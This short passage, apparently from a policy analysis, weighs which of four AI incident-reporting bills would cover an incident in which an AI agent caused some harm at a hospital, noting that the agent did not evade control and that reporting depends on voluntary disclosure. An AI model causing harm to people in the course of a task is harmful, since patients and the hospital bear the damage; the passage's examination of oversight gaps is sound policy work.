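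Of the four reporting bills, only Warner's would clearly cover this incident. The agent was not evading anyone's control, and the harm falls far below the other bills' thresholds for a catastrophe. Even under Warner's bill, the government would learn of the incident only if the hospital, the vendor or someone else chose to report it.
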